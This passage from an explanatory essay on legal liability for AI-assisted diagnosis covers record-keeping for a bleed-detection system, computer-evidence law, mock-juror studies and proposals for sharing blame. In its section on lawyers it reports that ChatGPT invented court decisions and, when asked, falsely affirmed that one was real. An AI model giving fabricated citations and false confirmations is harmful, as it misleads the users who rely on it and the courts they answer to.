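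The most serious difficulty is that institutional review can become a formality too. Cockburn cites research finding that only 25.6% of the digital health technologies deployed in NHS organisations were fully assured under the NHS's own safety standards. Democratic approval also suits a welfare agency better than a private hospital or insurer. Approving a system in advance does not settle who should answer to a particular patient, and a hospital would still need to know what its radiologist saw and did in that patient's case.

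### What the record should contain

Most of that information disappears unless the software saves it at the time.

| Item | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether an expert is testing the system that the hospital actually used |
| Input | Whether the software received the right scan, complete and unaltered |
| Output | Whether there was an alert, and how close the score was to the threshold |
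| Explanation as displayed | What the radiologist could have noticed |
| First judgement | Whether the output changed her mind |
| Final decision and reasons | What she decided and on what grounds |

Each entry also needs a time, so that a court can tell whether the first judgement really came first.

The hospital should save the explanation as an image because it may not be able to reproduce it later. The company may have replaced the model, or changed the colours and the threshold for shading a region. Some methods also involve chance. For example, LIME can produce a different explanation for the same case each time it runs.

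The reference group behind a SHAP explanation may have changed too. If a scan scored 0.90 and the group's average score was 0.20, the original explanation divided the difference of 0.70 among the features. If the company has since updated the group and the average is now 0.40, a new explanation divides only 0.50, and the features may rank differently. Both explanations could be accurate, but only the original was on the screen when the decision was made. Regenerating an explanation during a lawsuit also gives the company another chance to pick a convenient one.

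Reasons written after the patient's injury are also weak evidence. By then the radiologist knows where the bleed was and that she may be sued. She may sincerely remember considering that area, but the memory may come from what she has learned since. Reasons she typed before anyone knew the outcome are better evidence, but they could still justify a conclusion the software had already persuaded her to accept. The strongest evidence of independent judgement is therefore a finding she entered before the software's output appeared. A drop-down menu with "agree with AI" already selected provides almost no evidence of it.

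### Six months of logs and years to sue

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Like the act's other oversight duties, this one does not yet apply. It also covers less than the table above. The logs must help to identify risks and monitor the system, but the act does not specifically require a hospital using a bleed detector to save the displayed explanation or the radiologist's first judgement.

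Claims can arrive long after the logs have been deleted. Suppose a German hospital scans a patient on 1 September 2028, just after the duty to keep logs takes effect for medical devices, and she immediately learns everything she needs to sue the company. She has until September 2031 to sue, but the hospital may have deleted the logs in March 2029, 30 months before her deadline. If she learns of the defect later, the gap is longer. In England, where the AI Act does not apply, a child injured at four can normally sue until her twenty-first birthday.

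Other duties may require a hospital to keep some records for longer. German law requires doctors to keep a patient's file for ten years after treatment, and a court might treat the AI output as part of that file. The patient could also argue that six months is not an "appropriate" period for software that diagnoses disease. But data protection law discourages keeping personal data longer than necessary, so a cautious data protection officer might delete the logs as soon as six months have passed. A hospital can resolve this by recording why it needs the logs and keeping them at least until the ordinary limitation period ends.

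Deleting logs can also hurt the party that deletes them. Cockburn suggests that regulators could adopt a presumption against the operator or supplier when evidence is missing. Italian courts, and courts applying the Product Liability Directive, already have related powers when a party fails to disclose evidence.

### One record, two readings

Suppose the log for the patient with the missed bleed contains these entries:

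| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 02:14:05 | Radiologist opens the scan |
| 02:15:20 | First judgement: "Faint density at skull base, probably artefact" |
| 02:15:22 | AI output appears: score 0.04, no alert |
| 02:15:40 | Final report: "No bleed. Density likely artefact, AI negative" |

The word "probably" supports either side's account. The patient's lawyer would say that the radiologist noticed the bleed, had 18 seconds to reconsider, and decided against another scan because of the system's output. The radiologist's lawyer would say that she examined the scan for 75 seconds, identified the difficult area and judged it correctly on what was visible, and that the system only confirmed a conclusion she had already reached.

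Other records could change who is held liable. If the hospital warned her that the system often misses bleeds at the skull base, her reliance on a negative result looks careless. If it knew this but never told her, she has a strong argument that the hospital should pay. The log might also show that this was her 190th scan of the shift, which could help her case.

Without a record, the court would depend on the radiologist's memory and on an expert's opinion of the scan. Good records therefore usually help a careful reviewer and hurt a careless one. But staff who expect lawyers to read every note may write for the lawyers. A radiologist could learn to type "whole scan reviewed, AI considered" in every report, and the phrase would then not prove that she had done either.

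### When a computer record is presumed right

The timestamps could be wrong. The software might start timing when a file finishes loading on one workstation, even though the radiologist had already opened the scan on another. If courts assume that computer records are correct, they can convict innocent people, as they did in the prosecutions of British sub-postmasters, who ran local post offices.

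Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, showed shortfalls in Post Office branch accounts from 1999. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases connected with these figures. In 2019 the High Court found that the system had contained bugs that could cause the shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing most of the convictions. By 30 September 2026, victims had received over £1.7 billion in compensation, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

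The law of evidence made these prosecutions easier. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any faults had not affected the output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the record of a House of Lords debate on 11 February, explains that courts have since presumed computers to be reliable. A defendant could in theory rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault, but a sub-postmaster could see only her own branch's figures, while the Post Office and Fujitsu had the information about errors.

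A radiologist accused of spending six seconds on a scan could face a similar problem in a criminal case, because the hospital and the company would hold the technical data. Civil courts in England also normally accept business records without separate proof that the computer worked, though she could still dispute what the records show.

Reform has been slow. Amendment 61 to the Victims and Courts Bill would have restored section 69. *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing by the law reform charity JUSTICE, argued that AI makes such safeguards more important. The government has consulted on the presumption that computer evidence is reliable, and a minister, Lord Stockwood, has said that work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. But on 10 March, Hansard's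 *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) shows, a peer was still complaining about the "absurdity" of the presumption.

Restoring section 69 might not be enough. Fujitsu employees gave evidence for the prosecution that supported Horizon, so someone could probably have certified that it was working. Access to the system's error records would have helped the defendants more than a certificate. By the same reasoning, a hospital that relies on a log should have to disclose known faults in the logging software as well as produce a certificate.

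### The proposed American rule on AI evidence

American judges have considered a stricter test for AI conclusions, though not for computer records in general. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 already requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A party might avoid these requirements by submitting a computer's conclusion without an expert. The proposed Rule 707 would close this loophole. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the committee's example of an AI diagnostic report offered in a malpractice case to show that a doctor missed a diagnosis.

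The patient with the missed bleed might do that by running her scan through a newer system and submitting the result. Under the current draft, she would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system had reliably produced it. Furman (2026) sets out this draft and an explanatory note in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. Under the note, judges should consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. If nobody can explain the process, they should in most cases find that the party has not shown it to be reliable. However, an expert may overcome this by explaining how the developers trained the system and showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low.

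Even under a rule that treats opacity as a serious defect, good test results would suffice in place of an explanation. That seems right for deciding whether the newer system's diagnosis is correct, but test results would not settle what the original radiologist should have noticed.

The rule would probably not apply to the log of her reading either, because the log is evidence of what appeared on her screen and when, not an expert conclusion. The draft would probably not cover Horizon, which added up transactions, because it defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. Such records need only meet the lower standard for authenticity. Rule 901(b)(9) allows a party to meet that standard with evidence that a process or system produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that this provision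 confuses authenticity with reliability.

Rule 707 may never take effect. Some lawyers objected that the first version could cover ordinary location data and surveillance footage, and others that the cost of experts would favour wealthy parties. The committee narrowed the text in May 2026 but decided not to publish it for further comment yet. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts at a hearing in Boston on 15 October struggled to distinguish AI-generated evidence from the output of ordinary software. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Unless a new rule takes effect, when a party offers an AI diagnosis without an expert, the judge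 will have to decide under the existing rules whether a jury should see it.

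## How blame is assigned, and proposals to share it

If the patient with the missed bleed sued in the United States and her case went to trial, a jury would usually decide whether the radiologist had been careless. Very few juries have decided such cases involving AI advice, so researchers ask members of the public for verdicts on invented ones.

### Mock jurors and a missed bleed

In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues asked 1,334 adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. Each participant received one of five versions at random. In one version the radiologist had no AI. In the others, an AI system had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the system makes mistakes.

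| AI system in the story | Sided with the patient (missed bleed) |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| Missed the bleed too | 50.0% |
| Missed the bleed too, and participants learned its error rate | About 33% |
| Found the bleed | 72.9% |

For the missed cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found it and 63.5% when it had not.

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants judged them much more harshly when the AI had correctly flagged the problem. The experiment does not show that an AI that flags nothing protects a radiologist from blame, because the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance with at most about 270 people in each group.

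In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as "magic", and that learning its error rates corrects this and makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it. That would explain leniency towards a radiologist who dismissed a true flag, especially at a hospital where 68% of flags are false. It does not explain the drop from 50% to 33%, because in that case the AI agreed with the radiologist, so anyone who thought it infallible should already have excused her. Perhaps participants who heard how rarely the system misses a bleed concluded that this one was unusually hard to see.

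Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether the radiologist's conduct matters, in a study that *Nature Health* published in March 2026 (preprint: *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*). The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. Doctors gave the patient t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is dangerous for someone with a bleed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

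In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's output. In the other, the radiologist read the scan without the AI and then again with it. Participants sided with the patient in 106 of 142 cases (75%) after one reading and 74 of 140 (53%) after two. The difference is 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 11 to 33).

Participants judged a radiologist less harshly for missing the bleed in two readings than in one. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, jurors may reward a deliberate process and see a single reading as passive deference to the AI. The deference explanation is hard to reconcile with the scenario, in which the radiologist overruled the AI. The researchers did not investigate the reasons for the difference, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability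 perception*.

The results also do not show whether the second look helped or whether it helped that the first look came before the AI output. A third group, reading about a radiologist who looked twice with the output on the screen, would have separated these two effects. According to AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, nobody knows whether a double reading reduces liability when the AI also misses the abnormality, as in the case of the radiologist who cleared the patient's scan.

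### Following or rejecting a recommended dose

Jurors may also have to judge a doctor who followed bad advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) uses a case about chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. An AI system recommends either the standard dose of a drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepts the advice or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

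In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with American and German adults and with German hospital doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| Dose given | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
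|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

In 2020, doctors who gave the same dose scored 1.22 points higher when the AI agreed with them, whether the dose was standard (5.77 − 4.55) or not (5.09 − 3.87). Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common, but in 2023 the difference was 0.42 points for both doses, about a third as large. The two experiments recruited from different survey panels, so the actual change in people's views may be smaller than the difference between the results.

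The German doctors rated the fivefold dose as highly as the standard one if the AI had recommended it. If court-appointed experts think the same way, a German doctor has considerable protection when she follows unorthodox AI advice. But the doctors in the study worked at academic hospitals, and Tacconelli and colleagues caution that these doctors may lack the forensic experience of court-appointed experts.

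### What the experiments leave out

No mock-juror study seems to have tested whether an explanation of the AI's conclusion, such as a coloured patch on an image or a list of reasons, changes verdicts. Participants learned what the AI concluded, what the clinician did and sometimes how often the system is wrong, but not why the AI reached its conclusion. Their verdicts did change when they learned the error rate or saw that the clinician had done independent work.

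A patch over the bleed could make matters worse for the radiologist by showing jurors what she missed. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone points out an abnormality and jurors can see it for themselves, they find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. But a patch over a harmless spot might help her, because jurors could see why she distrusted the flag. An experiment could show participants the same missed bleed with a patch over the bleed, a patch elsewhere or no patch, and vary whether the radiologist had written down her reason for dismissing the flag.

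The existing results also come from people who read a short story alone, whereas real jurors hear experts for both sides and deliberate together. In Tobia and colleagues' study, the researchers excluded 693 of the 2,060 people who finished because they failed the comprehension checks. Every story ended in harm, so the results don't measure how often an approach leads to harm. English judges decide medical negligence claims without a jury, and most American claims settle before trial, although lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

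### The incentive to go along with the AI

Taken at face value, the verdicts imply that overruling a correct AI flag raises a radiologist's expected damages. Suppose a jury would award $1 million for the missed bleed. The expected award is $560,000 if she had no AI and $729,000 if she overruled an AI that had found the bleed, a difference of about $170,000 for the same misreading. In their model, Wei and colleagues assume a penalty of this kind for wrongly rejecting the system.

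A radiologist loses almost nothing by ordering another scan. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both of Bernstein's studies, says in Penn State's account that this gives radiologists a reason not to disagree with AI. The extra tests cause patients anxiety and discomfort and raise healthcare costs for everyone.

At the hypothetical hospital, retesting every flagged patient would mean 95 unnecessary scans for every 45 bleeds. That might be acceptable for a quick, safe scan. But in the emergency from the *Nature Health* study, a false flag could lead doctors to withhold the clot-dissolving drug from a stroke patient who needs it. That patient might be left disabled and never learn that a false flag was the reason, so the radiologist has less reason to fear a false flag than a missed bleed.

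Incorrect AI results can mislead radiologists even when they face no risk of a lawsuit. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer detection on chest x-rays, found that radiologists wrongly reported an abnormality in 51.4% of readings without AI and in 80.5% to 86.0% when the AI wrongly reported one. When the AI wrongly gave an all-clear, the share of cancers they missed rose from 2.7% to between 20.7% and 33.0%. Fear of liability would make radiologists more likely to follow false alarms, but it would have less effect on missed cancers, because an all-clear contains no flag that a lawyer could later accuse the radiologist of ignoring.

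### Lawyers who signed for invented cases

Courts have dealt much more often with lawyers whose filings contained citations made up by AI. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court decisions. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without checking them. The judge, Kevin Castel, imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He also faulted them for standing by the invented cases after the court questioned them.

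Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied yes. The answer was useless as a check, but a search of a legal database would have settled the question within minutes.

In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), a solicitor relied on his client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The High Court in London referred him to his regulator. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case, although only one of them had used ChatGPT. She found that their firm had taken reasonable steps to prevent such misuse and did not sanction it.

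These judges asked whether the lawyers had checked the citations, and did not need to know why a chatbot had invented them. Such strictness is fair because checking a citation is easy and conclusive, like checking a path drawn through Fok and Weld's maze. A radiologist has no database in which to look up whether a faint density is a bleed. The lawyers also faced penalties for misleading a court, rather than compensation claims from injured clients. The cases therefore support a strict duty to check where checking is easy, but they are a poor guide to what a radiologist should have noticed.

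A clinician's final say can also protect the developer. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, an Axios article (Bettelheim, 2026), gives the example of a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

### What doctors' organisations propose

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, wants to change this. Its annual survey found that 81% of doctors used AI in their work in 2026. Doctors ranked clear liability rules first among the regulatory steps needed to build trust (AMA, *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows*, 2026).

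On 29 October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) published a liability framework. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that it gives distinct duties to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. The AMA argues that physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of AI's development and deployment is outside their control.

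A policy that its delegates adopted on 9 November is more specific. According to Bettelheim and NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the AMA will press for these rules:

- Physicians are not liable for choosing not to use an AI tool or for declining its recommendation.
- If a defective AI product harms a patient, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor is liable, and a physician who used it as intended is not.
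- Hospitals, insurers and vendors are responsible for harmful errors by products that they require physicians to use.
- AI companies must carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

One of the AMA's reasons is that an AI system can make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may have no way to check the inputs. An explanation of how the system weighed those inputs would not show that one was missing.

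A law protecting doctors who reject AI advice would remove the penalty that mock jurors imposed for contradicting a correct flag. How far the protection extended would depend on the law's wording. A narrow law could stop a patient from arguing that contradicting the flag was careless in itself, but still let an expert testify that any competent radiologist would have seen the bleed. A broad law might protect a radiologist who dismissed the flag without opening the scan.

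The policy could also leave some patients without compensation. If the radiologist used the system as intended and it made one of its expected misses, a law loosely based on the AMA's wording might protect her, while the company could argue that such a miss is not a defect. The patient would then have nobody to sue except perhaps the hospital. The AMA's proposal is clearest about who should not pay, which is unsurprising because the AMA represents doctors.

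Explanations are a secondary part of the American Medical Association's plans. In *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, the association promises to promote transparency and explainability so that physicians have enough information to make sound decisions. Its examples include the sources of the medical evidence and a grade for the strength of that evidence, which a doctor can check more easily than a heat map.

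But better information may also increase a doctor's share of the blame. The AMA published a separate framework on 13 October for AI agents that perform clinical tasks. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that it assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. A radiologist who learns that the system often misses bleeds at the skull base knows more about the risks and can probably do more to prevent harm. A speaker on a 2025 AMA panel accepted this more openly than the later policy does. He called for mandatory transparency and also said that physicians using AI are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes, according to Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*.

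In Britain, Medical Protection wants law reform for similar reasons. Its "liability sink" paper also covers AI scribes, which draft clinical notes, and software that sorts patients by urgency. Phillips, a lawyer at Marks & Clerk, agrees that doctors are in an impossible position but hesitates to put all the blame on manufacturers. A patient may find it hard to pursue a provider that is abroad or insolvent. Negligence law also lets a court look at everyone involved, including hospital staff who bought a tool without testing it. But nobody can predict the result of a negligence claim until courts have decided more cases. Phillips suggests that professional bodies could reduce this uncertainty by issuing guidance on what a reasonable doctor does before accepting AI advice, because courts take such guidance into account.

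Professional guidance could do more for a radiologist than an explanation of the AI output on her screen. If the Royal College of Radiologists said that doctors should read every scan before opening the AI output, she would know what to do and could later prove that she had done it. The guidance would also make it much easier to sue a radiologist who skipped that step.

### Making the hospital pay

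Under enterprise liability, the organisation pays for harm from its activities, and the injured person need not sue the employee. In its usual form for hospitals, the patient must still prove that somebody was careless, but not who. A stricter form would not require fault.

Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, describe a case that makes sharing blame attractive. A clinic buys a system that outperforms its doctors, whose job is now only to check its output. Because checking is quicker than a full assessment, the clinic gives each doctor more patients. The doctors soon have too little time to think and accept whatever the system suggests. If one of them misses an error, she looks careless, even though the clinic created the conditions that made this likely. Giorgetti and colleagues warn that such a doctor becomes a "liability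 sponge", a term they take from Elish and Hwang. They doubt that explanations would protect her, since doctors cannot always use them effectively.

A hospital that paid for every such error would have a financial reason to limit caseloads and to test whether its doctors catch mistakes. Explanations would matter to it only if they reduced injuries. A display that mainly made the doctor easier to blame would not help the hospital, because it would pay either way.

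Small hospitals are the main difficulty. In the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026), the law professor Glenn Cohen says that some hospitals cannot afford to evaluate and monitor AI themselves. If a proper evaluation costs $300,000 a year (an invented figure), a hospital that reads 20,000 scans a year pays $15 per scan, and one that reads 2,000 pays $150. The small hospital might go without a useful system or use it untested. National approval would spread the cost, but Cohen also notes that a system's performance depends heavily on how a hospital implements it, so some local testing is unavoidable.

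Hospitals would rather have developers and vendors monitor performance, and argue that flaws are hard to find because many systems are "black boxes". Bettelheim reports that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Opacity is a fair reason for a hospital to demand the company's test data, but a weaker excuse for not counting missed bleeds, because a hospital can count them without knowing how the model works.

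### Dividing the bill by control

Many proposals combine these ideas by making each party liable for what it controls. *AI liability*, an opinion article in Becker's Hospital Review, would hold developers accountable for design, performance claims and known limitations; hospitals for local testing and workflow; and clinicians for appropriate use and for documenting why they followed or overrode the advice. The AMA puts the principle slightly differently in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, a Newsweek report (Tanner, 2026), saying that accountability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm.

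Suppose a court values the patient's injury at £800,000. The company knew about the weakness at the skull base and told the hospital, the hospital did not tell its radiologists, and the radiologist read the scan too quickly at the end of a shift of 190 scans. A court might divide the damages like this:

| Party | What it controlled | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | The system's weakness and the warning about it | 30% | £240,000 |
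| Hospital | The caseload and what staff knew | 50% | £400,000 |
| Radiologist | How she read this scan | 20% | £160,000 |

The percentages are invented, and the strongest objection to such schemes is that they are hard to choose. Giorgetti and colleagues say it is unclear which factors should count and how to weigh them. Three defendants, each with its own experts, could also spend more arguing about the shares than the patient receives.

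How much the patient recovers also depends on whether liability is joint and several. If it is, she can collect the whole £800,000 from any liable party, and the defendants divide the cost among themselves. If each party owes only its own share and the company is bankrupt, she gets £560,000. Control-based shares are much fairer to her when they govern only what the defendants owe each other.

Explanations could change these shares. The radiologist's share should rise if a faithful display had marked the bleed, and the company's should rise if the display had confidently marked harmless tissue for reasons unconnected with the model's output. The Becker's article puts more weight on version histories and time-stamped logs than on explanations. It also requires a clinician to remain the final decision-maker, so under its framework the radiologist could still be the easiest person to blame if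 the other parties' records are missing.

### Insurance and safe harbours

Insurance ensures there is money to pay a patient, and it can also reward a hospital for effective review. At the hospital from the Learned Hand example, the 30 bleeds a year that both the system and the radiologists miss have an expected cost of £2.4 million, or £120 per scan. If the radiologists caught ten more of them, the expected cost would fall to £80 per scan. An insurer that trusted those figures could lower the premium accordingly, whether the improvement came from explanations, smaller caseloads or reading the scan first.

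The market for insuring AI is young, and insurers need years of claims to set reliable prices. Tanner reports that Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI takes this as a sign that technology companies may come to accept shared liability, particularly for systems that act with some independence. A company whose product leaves every final decision to a doctor has less reason to accept it. Anderson says that for now the health system is responsible when something goes wrong.

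A safe harbour protects people from liability if they meet conditions the law sets in advance. In 2025 the American senator Cynthia Lummis proposed one for AI developers in a bill called the RISE Act. It would protect a developer from civil claims when a professional such as a doctor uses its product, if the developer has published technical documentation. The professional would remain responsible for using the product with care. The bill would therefore shift liability to the doctor once the developer published the documentation, even if she had no time to read it.

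A safe harbour for clinicians could require the conduct that mock jurors rewarded. The law might protect a radiologist who recorded her own finding before seeing the system's output, worked within a set caseload and gave a reason for her final decision. She could meet all three conditions and still read the scan badly, for instance by typing "no bleed" after a glance and repeating it once the output appeared. A legislature could reduce that risk by also requiring the hospital to show, using planted errors, that its radiologists catch a minimum share of the system's mistakes. It would then have to set that share and decide who compensates patients whose bleeds both the system and the radiologist miss.
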